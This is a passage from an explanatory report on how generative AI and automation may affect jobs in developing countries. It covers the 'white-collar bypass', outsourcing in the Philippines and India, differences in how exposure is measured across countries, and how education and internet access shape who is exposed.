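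Exposure measures count only the jobs that exist today. As countries grew richer, workers moved from farms to factories and offices, and clerical jobs gave many women and young people their first regular wage. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does so much routine office work that firms in poor countries never create most of these clerical jobs. They compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment in later developers tends to peak at lower incomes than it did in Europe or North America.

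Suppose that over 20 years of growth, 20% of workers in the table's poor country would have moved from farming to clerical work, but with AI, firms need only a quarter as many new clerks. The share of clerks then rises from 10% to 15% instead of 30%, and the 15% of workers who would otherwise have become clerks stay in farming or look for other work.

No firm in this example has dismissed anyone, so there is no displacement to record. The country's exposure score would be lower with the bypass than without it, at about 0.26 instead of 0.33, because fewer people have exposed jobs. A government that tracked only exposure and redundancies would therefore miss the problem.

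The missing jobs would be good ones by local standards. In 16 Latin American and African countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that occupations whose workers had below-median household income or spending were exposed only at gradient 1, while the higher gradients were more common above the median. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Office industries can also account for a larger share of growth than of jobs. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

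The bypass is a forecast, and the data so far don't show whether it is correct. The World Bank found that the sectors most exposed to AI gained employment share in developing countries between 2012 and 2023. That is little evidence against the forecast, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so nearly all of the growth came before firms could use a language model.

The World Bank also describes how AI could create office jobs. If software handles the more expert parts of an occupation, people with less training can enter it, and small firms can take on work that once needed specialists. For example, a workshop that cannot find a qualified bookkeeper might hire a school-leaver and give her an AI accounting assistant.

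Whether AI increases or reduces office employment in poor countries depends on what limits that employment now. If the limit is a lack of trained people, AI could ease the shortage and employment could rise. If firms can find enough clerks without AI, it mostly reduces how many they need. Both conditions probably exist in the same countries, which are short of accountants and programmers but have plenty of secondary-school graduates looking for desk jobs. The argument that employment will rise would be stronger if AI could check a beginner's ledger but not keep one alone, and it weakens as AI agents improve.

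### Robots and factory economies

Language models can't do physical tasks such as tightening a bolt or sewing a sleeve, so an employer needs robots to replace machine operators and assemblers. In the data of Gmyrek and colleagues, routine manual work is least common in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, so a country with many machine operators and assemblers gets a low exposure score.

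Workers in the same industry can have different exposure to AI because their occupations differ. An accounts clerk at a car plant works in manufacturing but has the same kind of exposure as other clerks. In a manufacturing economy, language models therefore affect office jobs, while robots affect jobs on the production lines, where most people work.

Generative AI can spread faster than robots. A firm can give all its clerks a new model overnight and get the next improvement through the same subscription. A manufacturer has to buy a robot, rebuild part of the line around it, train people to maintain it and recover the cost over several years, and repeat this in each plant. But car makers have used robots for decades, so some of the disruption that a factory economy can expect from machines has already happened. The rest depends on advances in hardware that a generative AI index doesn't measure.

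Countries rank differently on measures that include machinery. Slovakia ranked first in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study, and China leads Garg and colleagues' list, probably partly because of its huge manufacturing sector.

The World Bank expects that robots able to handle complex tasks would make low wages less of an advantage. Poor countries would then find it harder to create factory jobs by exporting cheaply made goods, which is how several Asian countries industrialised. A country could lose such jobs without installing any robots itself, for example if a foreign clothing brand automates a plant near its customers and stops ordering from abroad.

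So far, the AI boom has brought work to some factories. The World Bank reports that goods used to build and run AI systems, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% at the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. In Malaysia, AI may be adding factory jobs while it threatens accounting jobs.

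### Work for foreign clients

Some poor countries already have a large office workforce because they do office work for rich ones. Workers in the Philippines answer telephones for American banks and retailers, and workers in India write and maintain those companies' software. In these industries, the client often decides whether a person or a machine does the work, rather than the employer in Manila or Bengaluru.

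If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with a voice agent, the adoption happens in the United States and the job disappears in the Philippines. In the formula for lost work, the profitable share *p* and the adopted share *a* therefore depend on the bank's costs and habits. The bank also doesn't have to dismiss anyone, because it can let the call centre's contract run out.

Domestic adoption is therefore a poor guide to the risk. According to the World Bank, 4.7% of internet users in lower-middle-income countries, which include India and the Philippines, used ChatGPT in April 2025. The share was nearly 25% in high-income countries, where most of the clients are.

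The risk is also hard to see in national averages. If 4% of a country's workers were in call centres with an exposure score of 0.7, and everyone else averaged 0.2, national exposure would be 0.22, only slightly above the 0.20 it would be without call centres. But if foreign clients handed half of the calls to AI, about 2% of the country's workers could lose their jobs, perhaps within one round of contract renewals.

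Hiring in South Asia fits this account. Using a sample of 196,202 firms, the World Bank estimates that moving from the lower to the upper quartile of AI exposure was associated with a 1.6% fall in job postings after ChatGPT's release. The effect was larger at globally connected firms, such as the local affiliates of multinationals, than at local ones. But local firms have also been slower to adopt AI, so pressure from abroad may not fully explain the difference.

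Freelancers seem to have been affected first. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of positions outsourced to developing countries on one of the largest online marketplaces for services fell by an average of 39%, and the value of contracts fell by 48%, according to a study by Betai and Chen that Gmyrek and colleagues cite. A client can drop a freelance translator overnight, whereas a call centre usually has a contract for years. The World Bank mentions other studies in which AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect, so this marketplace may not be typical.

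#### The Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and it was still adding workers in late 2026. Quiambao (2026) reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* that contact centres alone had 1.68 million workers. The World Bank's figure of 1.3 million for the whole outsourcing sector is hard to reconcile with these numbers and may be an older count.

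However, *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment is growing more slowly than before while export revenue keeps rising. The industry's targets for 2026 were 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in exports, according to *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (Ayeng, 2026). (IBPAP is the industry's trade association.) Meeting those targets would mean 5% more revenue than in 2025 with 3.7% more workers.

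In July 2026, IBPAP lowered its 2028 revenue and jobs forecasts for the IT-BPM industry, according to 菲律宾商报's *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測* (2026). It now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion (Quiambao, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, 2026).

In a study that the World Bank cites, customer-support agents with an AI assistant produced 15% more. Suppose all workers in the Philippine industry gain that much by 2028 and clients pay the same for each piece of work. At the top of the industry's forecast range, revenue would be 26% above its 2025 level, and the industry would need about 10% more workers than in 2025. At the bottom, revenue would be 8% higher, and it would need about 6% fewer workers, a loss of some 110,000 jobs. This rough calculation leaves out AI voice agents that handle calls on their own.

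The contact centres' association credits AI with creating new services and job categories. IBPAP's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, said that the industry's strategy had moved from expanding headcount to building AI skills and higher-value services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). This shift may well protect revenue, but it will probably leave fewer entry-level phone jobs for school-leavers.

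#### India

India's five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). The 2025 figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. The five firms employ more than a million people, so the 2026 additions increased their workforce by less than 2%. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September. Infosys had 332,542, only 551 more than a year before (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026).

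It is unclear how much of the slow hiring is due to AI. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight blames weak demand and expects the smallest annual increase in staff in a decade. He told Business Standard that headcount and revenue were still growing at similar rates. If AI were already replacing programmers on a large scale, revenue should be growing faster than headcount.

Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, sees AI affecting particular jobs. She said firms were laying off more people than they replaced in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, especially those with five to 12 years' experience. Openings in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering were growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3%. Both accounts can be right, because the total can barely change even when some roles grow and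 others shrink substantially.

The evidence on beginners conflicts. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced online job postings in India most for entry-level office workers. Yet new graduates made up 60% to 65% of the net increase at the five big firms. These firms recruit many graduates directly from engineering colleges, and online postings may not include those jobs, so beginners could be doing better at these firms than in the rest of the market.

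Indian firms also point to new business from AI. According to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026), TCS had revenue of $7.64 billion in the quarter to September 2026, up 2.4% from a year earlier, and put its AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion. That is about 10% of its total revenue. Infosys put its AI share at 10.5%, though the two companies measure it differently.

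New AI revenue doesn't necessarily mean more work overall. TCS's non-AI revenue was about $6.87 billion in the quarter, compared with total revenue of about $7.46 billion a year earlier. Unless AI already accounted for around $600 million of that earlier total, the non-AI business has shrunk and some of the new work has replaced old work. The effect on jobs then depends on whether a dollar of AI revenue requires as many people as a dollar of software maintenance did, which the companies' figures don't show.

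Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up service exports, on a smaller scale. The World Bank considers them vulnerable because educated young people there already struggle to find formal jobs. Youth unemployment exceeds 25% to 30% in some countries in the region.

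## How the same occupation differs between countries

An accounts clerk in Luxembourg might spend her day on the few invoices the accounting software could not match. A clerk in Nairobi might copy figures from paper receipts into a ledger and carry it across town for the owner to sign. Both clerks have the same occupation code, so they are given the same fixed score.

Workers in the same occupation can differ in their exposure to AI between countries because they do different tasks, or because the same task is easier to automate in one country, for example where suppliers send invoices electronically. Surveys of workers can measure differences in tasks, but local conditions are harder to measure, and the most ambitious attempt to do so relies on a language model's judgement.

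### Splitting a gap in exposure

Suppose that, in the earlier example, clerks score 0.6 in the rich country but only 0.4 in the poor one, where more of their work is on paper. Shop workers score 0.3 in the rich country and 0.2 in the poor one, and farmers score 0.1 in both. The rich country's exposure is still 0.43, but the poor country's falls from 0.23 to 0.17, so the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.26.

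A shift-share decomposition splits this gap into the effects of occupational mix, task content and their interaction. Let *S* and *E* be an occupation's employment share and exposure score in the rich country, and *s* and *e* the same quantities in the poor one. Adding up over all occupations (Σ), the three effects in that order are:

gap = Σ (*s* − *S*) × *E* + Σ *S* × (*e* − *E*) + Σ (*s* − *S*) × (*e* − *E*)

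| | Share, rich (*S*) | Share, poor (*s*) | Score, rich (*E*) | Score, poor (*e*) | Mix | Task content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Shop workers | 40% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Farmers | 10% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | −0.20 | −0.14 | +0.08 |

A study with fixed scores would find the difference shown in the mix column. The task-content column counts the clerks' lower score as if half of the poor country's workers were clerks. The interaction of +0.08 corrects for this, since only 10% are.

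### Scores from workers' own answers

In *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) measured how much the work done under the same job title varies between countries. They started from Felten, Raj and Seamans's index of AI exposure, which is based on the abilities each occupation requires. O*NET records these abilities only for American occupations, so they looked for questions in the PIAAC skills survey that could serve as proxies.

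They chose 18 questions, such as how often a worker reads invoices, uses a spreadsheet, gives presentations or does long stretches of physical work. For each of 35 abilities, they used American data to estimate how an occupation's need for the ability relates to its workers' answers to between three and eight of the questions. With those estimates, they could predict from anyone's answers how much her job draws on each ability:

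worker's score = Σ (ability's link to AI × predicted need for the ability) ÷ number of relevant abilities

Across American occupations, the new scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the original index, so little is lost by using survey answers.

Lewandowski and colleagues then applied the American formula to survey answers from workers in 53 countries, so two clerks who gave different answers got different scores. Most of the data came from PIAAC, with STEP surveys for 12 low- and middle-income countries and a similar survey of Chinese cities. For another 55 countries without a suitable survey, they predicted each occupation's score from national characteristics such as income, internet use and urbanisation.

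The results are in US standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary among American workers. With fixed scores, average exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average. With scores based on local survey answers, the gap is 0.8. If American scores follow a bell curve, the average worker in these countries would rank at about the 31st percentile of American workers on the fixed scores and the 21st on the survey-based ones. As a check, the team also gave every country the American survey-based scores. The results were close to those from the original index, so the wider gap comes from differences in what workers do, not from the change of method.

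To see why countries differ, Lewandowski and colleagues split each country's gap with the United States as in the table, and then measured how closely each part moves with the whole:

share of variance = covariance of the part with the total gap ÷ variance of the total gap

Task content accounts for 78% of the variance, occupational mix for 31% and the interaction for −9%. The interaction is negative because managers, professionals and technicians have lower scores in poorer countries than in the United States but also make up a smaller share of workers, so their lower scores reduce the average less.

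In the paper's introduction, occupational mix accounts for only 22%, probably because that figure combines the mix (31%) with the interaction (−9%). Task content accounts for 78% in both places.

That figure has changed between versions, however. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), an earlier version covering 103 countries, attributed about 47% of the variation to task content. The latest version, *Workers’ Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2026), still reports the gap of 0.8 and attributes it largely to task content. Tasks seem to matter a great deal, but the exact share is less certain.

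A fixed score is a better guide to an accounts clerk's exposure than to an engineer's. The survey-based scores of managers, professionals and technicians rise clearly with national income. Clerical workers have the highest scores in every income group, and their scores change little with income except in the very richest countries, especially those in Scandinavia.

The choice of scores also affects where the exposed jobs are. The World Bank estimates that most jobs at risk of automation are in developing countries. In Lewandowski and colleagues' data, high-income countries have 26% of workers but 59% of those in the most exposed quarter of jobs worldwide, while low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40% of workers but 17% of the most exposed. The two results give different answers about where AI will change the most work, but they don't contradict each other outright, because Lewandowski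 and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish jobs that AI would replace from jobs that it would help with.

### What the surveys leave out

STEP covers only towns and cities, so Lewandowski and colleagues dropped farmers from every country. Farming is one of the biggest differences in occupational mix between rich and poor countries, so leaving it out affects the split. In the invented example, leaving out farmers cuts the mix effect from 0.20 to 0.11 and raises the task-content effect from 0.14 to 0.16, making task content the larger of the two. The 78% therefore applies only to work outside farming, and task content's share would probably be smaller if the data covered whole workforces.

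The STEP interviews are also more than a decade old, and the tasks in an occupation can change over that time. In 13 high-income countries with two rounds of PIAAC, average exposure rose between the 2010s and the early 2020s in all but Hungary, mainly because people in the same occupations were doing different work. The scores for clerks in Ghana don't reflect any changes in their work since 2013.

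STEP also has fewer questions and coarser answers than PIAAC. Across countries, scores that use only the information available in STEP have a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuller scores, so a country's rank depends partly on how detailed the questionnaire is.

The American formula may cause a more basic error by underrating analytical work done without a computer. How often a worker uses email helps to predict most of the 35 abilities, because people in the United States who use email a lot also tend to read, reason and write a lot. A clerk who does the same reasoning with a paper ledger would report never using email, so her score would be too low. This could explain some of the close link that Lewandowski and colleagues found between exposure and computer use.

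The gap remains despite these problems, but they affect its size in ways that are hard to estimate. The sample also has no country poorer than Kenya, and the team chose not to extend its predictions to poorer countries, so the gap of 0.8 doesn't describe countries such as South Sudan.

### Correcting the ILO's scores

*Disruption without Dividend?*, by Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO, tests whether the ILO's index fits poorer countries. It uses PIAAC and STEP data from 46 countries to compare workers with the same fixed exposure on their computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work (such as reading and problem-solving) and non-routine interpersonal work (such as advising and negotiating).

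At the same level of exposure, workers in high-income countries used computers more and did more analytical and interpersonal work, while those in middle-income countries did more routine manual work. The difference was clearest for analytical work, which increased from the first exposure gradient to the third in high-income countries but stayed low and fairly flat in middle-income countries.

Seven countries, including Belgium, Poland and Chile, had detailed occupation codes. The link between exposure and tasks was similar in most of them, though Chileans did more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. All seven are high-income countries, so this similarity suggests that fixed scores work reasonably well for comparing rich countries with each other.

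Gmyrek and colleagues then estimated how an occupation's exposure relates to the four kinds of work across all 46 countries, and replaced each fixed score with one predicted from local tasks. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking, Japan and Singapore moved up, and exposure followed national income more closely. The team concludes that fixed scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries. Their own estimate that 15% of jobs in low-income countries are exposed uses the original scores, so it is probably too high as well.

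Both teams used the same two surveys, so this result doesn't independently confirm Lewandowski and colleagues' result. Gmyrek and colleagues also had to fill in missing STEP data, because on average 38% of workers gave no answer to questions about reading. They used PIAAC to estimate how each kind of task relates to computer use, then used that relationship to predict tasks in the STEP countries. The finding that Ghanaians do less analytical work is therefore largely inferred from how much they use computers. Caunedo, Keller and Shin, who developed this method, found that its predictions correlate strongly with workers' direct answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

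#### Does the World Bank correct for this?

The ILO describes the paper as a background study for the *World Development Report 2026*, which estimates that AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation. That estimate probably does not correct for task content. A count of jobs at risk depends on how occupations are sorted into gradients, and in the background paper Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted only the average scores and chose not to sort occupations into new gradients.

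If the World Bank used fixed scores, its figures for poorer countries are probably too high, but not all by the same amount. The 4.5% of jobs at risk are largely clerical, and the exposure of clerical jobs varies relatively little with national income in Lewandowski and colleagues' data. The 16.2% of jobs that AI could make more productive include many managers and technicians, whose work varies more. Correcting the scores would therefore lower the estimated benefits more than the estimated risk. It would also weaken the World Bank's more hopeful finding, that AI could improve almost as large a share of jobs in poor countries as in rich ones.

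### The same task in 124 economies

In the *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg and colleagues compare the same tasks across countries. They gave one of Google's Gemini models short descriptions of 18,797 tasks from O*NET, pairing each with the names of 124 economies in turn, which produced 2.33 million labels. They asked the model to judge what technology could do in ordinary workplaces in that economy around 2026, excluding pilot projects and unusually advanced firms.

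The model gave each task a level from 0 to 3. Tasks at levels 2 and 3, where typical employers could use less labour, count as exposed. A task where a tool only makes the work a little easier gets a 1 and doesn't count. For example, the model labelled preparing reports on pupils as exposed in China, on the grounds that software can combine the data and draft the text. It labelled the same task as not exposed in Chad, because school records there are scattered and mostly on paper.

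The exposed shares range from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Each is a share of this common list of tasks, so it doesn't depend on how many people in the country work in each occupation.

Using American labels everywhere would change the results much more for poor countries than for rich ones. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Garg and colleagues count about 15% of tasks as exposed on average in the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Using American labels would nearly quadruple that figure.

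The ranking of occupations by exposure differs less between countries than the level of exposure does. The typical rank correlation with the American ranking is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. Garg and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in exposure came from differences between occupations that hold in every country, 44% from differences between countries that affect all occupations, and only 7% from particular combinations of occupation and country. A researcher who uses the same scores for every country could therefore correct much of the error by lowering all of them in poor countries, though some occupations would still be in the wrong order.

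#### Automation without AI

The *Atlas* also finds that AI is central to automating about 6% of tasks in low-income countries and 43% in high-income ones, a wider gap than for automation as a whole. Simple rule-based software, such as a program that calculates payroll, accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries but only about a quarter in high-income ones.

Bookkeeping clerks average 2.91 on the 0-to-3 scale in high-income countries and 1.85 in low-income ones, so they are somewhat less exposed in poorer countries. But clerks who prepare bills in low-income countries still have 69% of their tasks exposed, and in the model's projections, technology replaces labour rather than assisting it in most of those tasks. AI is central to only 10% of the exposed tasks, compared with 65% in high-income countries. An index that counts only AI would make these clerks look safe,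 even though ordinary accounting software could do much of their work.

#### Why China comes first

China's lead depends on counting every kind of automation. Machines that do physical work account for about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. Office software needs digital records. When Garg and colleagues analysed the explanations the model generated for its labels, machinery, digital records and connected systems came up far more often for countries where a task was exposed than for countries where the same task was not. China probably does well on all three. Its huge manufacturing workforce doesn't enter the calculation, but it may matter indirectly, since a model that associates China with highly automated factories is more likely to label a physical task there as one a machine could do.

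China's lead is also small. Its average exposure is 61.6%, compared with 58% in the high-income countries of East Asia and the Pacific, 57% in North America and 56% in the high-income countries of Europe and Central Asia. A different model could easily change the order of countries this close together. China's position alongside much richer countries is more notable than its first place.

### Testing the model's judgement

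The prompt named the country but gave no other information about it. The model's information about schools in Chad came from its training data, which probably contain far less about Chad than about the United States. The labels could therefore reflect a generalization that little can be automated in poor countries, with a plausible reason added afterward.

Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. A few broad development indicators explain about 93% of the differences between countries in average exposure. Once Garg and colleagues removed the average for each income group, the same indicators explained only about 11% of the remaining differences. These remaining differences, such as the one between Kenya and Ghana, might reflect real local knowledge or noise.

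The team checked the labels against data on the technology that firms use. In a World Bank survey covering 12 countries, they predicted how advanced firms' technology was in each country using a model fitted to the other 11. Country-specific scores reduced the typical error by 12.6% compared with fixed industry scores, and did better in 11 of the 12 countries. But this was an easy test, because fixed scores are the same in every country. Almost any measure that rises with national income would probably have improved the predictions.

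A comparison with European data was a harder test, because the baseline already included a measure of each country's readiness for AI. Adding the country-specific labels reduced the typical error in predicting the share of firms that use AI from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points and improved predictions in 19 of 23 countries. But the labels ranked industries within a country no better than labels from other countries did. In the World Bank survey, too, almost all the improvement came from broad differences between countries.

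A finer test is possible with data on what people in 95 countries do with the same AI system, Claude. An activity that the *Atlas* scores higher in one country than elsewhere tends to make up a larger share of that country's Claude use. The relationship is very weak for single tasks, whose share of use rises by 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of exposure. For broad groups of activities, the figure is 0.19. For physical work, the *Atlas* measure of exposure to machines has a correlation of 0.69 with the share of manufacturers that use robots across 23 European countries.

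Garg and colleagues also had an OpenAI model label the tasks. Its exposed-or-not labels matched the original model's in 75% of cases, and its exposure levels were within one level of the original's in 95%. The prompts in this test didn't name a country, so we don't know whether the two models' labels would match for Chad. When the team reworded the instructions for the original model, between 84% and 89% of its exposed-or-not labels stayed the same.

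The task list is also limited because O*NET describes American work. If clerks in Nairobi spend their mornings carrying ledgers across town, that task isn't on the list for any country. Surveys better measure how people divide their time, but they too cover only the activities their designers thought to include. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that individual labels still need checking against local evidence. Employers and workers in a few poor countries could check them by rating a sample of the same tasks.

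For now, the *Atlas* is more useful for comparing groups of countries than for ranking neighbours or assessing a single task. It and the surveys have quite different weaknesses but reach the same main conclusion, that fixed scores suit rich countries fairly well and overstate exposure in poor ones. That may not remain true. If the firm in Nairobi replaces its ledger with an accounting package, its clerk's exposure could approach that of her counterpart in Luxembourg within months, while her job title and fixed score stay the same.

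## Education and internet access

A firm in Nairobi needs a computer, usually an internet connection, and a clerk who can use both before it can replace its ledger with accounting software. Without these, the firm can't automate the clerk's work, but the clerk can't get help from AI either.

Education moves people into office and professional jobs, where AI can do more of the work than on a farm or a building site. But it also helps them use AI well and find another job if they lose the one they have.

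### Graduates are exposed in rich and poor countries

In low-income countries, 32.5% of graduates have jobs exposed to generative AI, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries, according to Gmyrek and colleagues in *Disruption without Dividend?*. They count anyone who began higher education as a graduate. The gap is much wider among all workers, at about 15% and 32%. Since people with similar schooling have similar exposure, national exposure is low in poor countries largely because few workers there have much schooling.

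Expanding education therefore tends to raise a country's exposure. Suppose 5% of workers in a poor country are graduates, and that 32.5% of graduates and 14% of everyone else have exposed jobs. National exposure is then 14.9%. If the share of graduates rises to 20% and the new graduates find the same kinds of jobs as existing graduates, exposure rises to 17.7%.

Higher education raises a worker's risk of automation more than the chance of being helped by AI. Regression results from Gmyrek and colleagues imply that a graduate's odds of having a job at risk, rather than one with little or no exposure, are about three times those of a secondary-school leaver of the same sex and age in the same sector. For jobs that AI would mainly help with, the graduate's odds are 1.6 times as high.

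These figures use fixed scores, so part of the similarity between graduates comes from the method. Education also matters within occupations. On the survey-based scores of Lewandowski and colleagues, workers with higher education are 0.70 US standard deviations above otherwise similar workers with only primary schooling, and 0.40 above them in the same detailed occupation. A graduate clerk probably does more reading and analysis than a colleague who left school at 12.

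### Computers, schooling and literacy

To find out what goes with high exposure, Lewandowski and colleagues fitted a model to data on up to 200,000 workers. It predicts each worker's survey-based score from several groups of characteristics:

exposure = computer use + human capital + occupation + firms and trade + national development + survey round

Computer use is the share of workers in the same country and industry who use a computer. Human capital covers education, literacy (measured by a reading test), sex and age. The team then averaged each part by country and calculated its share of the variance between countries, with the same covariance formula they used to split the variance between tasks and occupations.

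Each of the seven versions uses a different measure of national development. The table gives the results for three of them as percentages of the variance between countries.

| | With national income | With an index of digital development | With the Human Capital Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 41.0 | 44.5 | 24.0 |
| Human capital of workers | 16.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Occupation | 19.5 | 19.4 | 19.2 |
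| Firms and trade | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| National development | 0.8 | −4.4 | 15.8 |
| Survey round | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Total explained | 84.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

Across all seven versions, computer use accounts for 24% to 45% of the variance and human capital for about 17%. Literacy alone accounts for about 10%, more than education, sex and age together. This makes sense if people with the same school certificate read at different levels in different countries.

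Computers matter more than schooling in some versions of the analysis but not in others. When the Human Capital Index, which combines schooling, test scores and health, replaces national income, the share attributed to computer use falls to 24%, while workers' human capital and the national index together account for 32%. Countries with good schools tend to have more computers at work, so the data can't cleanly separate the two.

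#### Why these are correlations

The surveys are snapshots, so they don't show the direction of causation. A country may have high exposure because its offices have computers, or it may have bought computers because its people already did analytical work. Good management or cheap capital could also lead to both computer use and analytical work. Lewandowski and colleagues say their results describe how tasks are distributed and don't estimate causal effects. They argue that one worker has little influence on computer use across her industry. That reduces the problem of reverse causation for individuals, but doesn't rule out causes that affect the whole industry.

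Some of the 24% to 45% probably also reflects the exposure score itself, which rests partly on how often people use email and spreadsheets.

In 13 high-income countries with two rounds of data, growing computer use contributed most to the rise in exposure between the 2010s and the 2020s. The team calculated this contribution with the coefficients from the same model, so the result has the same weaknesses even though it follows countries over time.

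#### Why occupation accounts for less here

Occupation accounts for about 19% of the variance in this model, but for 31% in the shift-share split. The two methods treat overlapping causes differently. Suppose clerks score 0.3 more than shop workers, and a rich country has 40 percentage points more clerks and 40 points fewer shop workers than a poor one. A shift-share split puts the whole difference down to occupation:

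0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Clerks also tend to have more schooling and work in places with more computers. If they score only 0.15 more than shop workers with the same schooling and computer use, the regression attributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to occupation and the other 0.06 to schooling and computers.

The regression also leaves out nine countries, including China and Japan, for lack of data. Both occupational shares are correct, but only the 31% measures the full effect of a different mix of jobs.

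### Exposed workers with internet access

People can't use a cloud-based AI model without internet access, so Gmyrek and colleagues divided exposed workers in 49 countries into those with and without it. For most of these countries, they had survey answers. In the Latin American and West African surveys, respondents reported whether their household had a connection. For the PIAAC surveys, the team inferred access from how people used computers and phones outside work.

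Another 18 surveys had no usable question about internet access. For these, the team predicted access from each person's sex, age, education, occupation and industry, and from national data on factors such as electricity and mobile subscriptions. If an exposed clerk has a predicted 70% chance of having access, she counts as 0.7 of an exposed worker with access and 0.3 of one without.

In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the workers in those jobs have internet access:

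0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2% of all workers

Out of 1,000 Malian workers, 120 have exposed jobs, and 12 of those workers are online. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online. The share of workers with exposed jobs is less than three times as high there as in Mali, but the share who also have internet access is about 28 times as high.

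The Malian survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and more people may have internet connections now. The national figure of 1.2% is also hard to reconcile with one reading of another result in the paper. In the richest fifth of Malian households, 26% of workers have jobs that AI could help with, but "only 22 percent" have the necessary access. If this means 22% of those workers, it fits the national figure, and nearly all the exposed workers who are online belong to the richest fifth. If it means 22% of all workers in the richest fifth, the national figure should be above 4%.

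The predicted figures are even weaker. The model classified 83% of people correctly where the team could check it against survey answers. But the countries whose figures rely on it include India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and none of the surveys used to build it came from South Asia.

### Small buffer, big bottlenecks

Poor internet access could protect jobs as well as hold back productivity. Gmyrek and colleagues think the second effect is much larger, and call this "small buffer, big bottlenecks", a phrase from their earlier work on Latin America.

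Being offline protects some jobs that AI could automate, but this buffer is small because these are mostly office jobs, which tend to be online even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates have jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. The paper's conclusion changes the wording to "no buffer", which is an overstatement because the other 28% are offline.

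Lack of internet access is the main obstacle for workers whom AI could help. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau, where the share among drivers of cars, taxis and vans is 7.8%. A shop assistant without it can't use AI to track stock, while an accounts clerk in the capital may already use software that will soon do part of her job. Poor countries could therefore lose office jobs before most of their workers gain anything from AI.

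The next table illustrates the argument with rough numbers for 1,000 workers in a low-income country. It uses Gmyrek and colleagues' upper limit of 3% for jobs at risk and assumes AI could help workers in the remaining exposed jobs, about 12%. The shares of workers who are online come from data on graduates in at-risk jobs and on exposed workers in Mali, so the table is not an estimate for any country.

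| | Jobs per 1,000 workers | Share online | Workers online |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 30 | 72% | 22 |
| AI could help | 120 | 10% | 12 |

Based on occupation alone, AI could help four workers for every one it puts at risk. But among workers who are online, those at risk outnumber those it could help by almost two to one.

In low-income countries, only 22 workers in 1,000 have jobs at risk and are online, and AI won't replace all of them. Job losses on this scale would hardly show in national employment figures. They would matter more to graduates, about 9.5% of whom have jobs at risk and are online (13.2% × 72%). Governments in these countries also have less money and fewer institutions to help people who lose their jobs.

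Lack of internet access also looks like a smaller obstacle when richer countries are included. Of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could help with in the countries studied, 66.9 million, or 15%, have no internet access. In low-income countries, the true share without access is probably higher than the available data show, because the sample covers less than a third of employment there.

Another weakness is that the data mostly describe internet access at home, while automation depends on the employer's connection. A firm can replace a clerk with software whether or not she has broadband at home, so the buffer may be even smaller than 28%. The household data are more useful for a self-employed driver, because the connection that matters is the one on his own phone.

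Internet access alone doesn't make automation worthwhile where wages are low. The evidence suggests that poor connections protect few office jobs, but it doesn't show that the unprotected jobs will disappear before other workers benefit.

### AI on a basic phone

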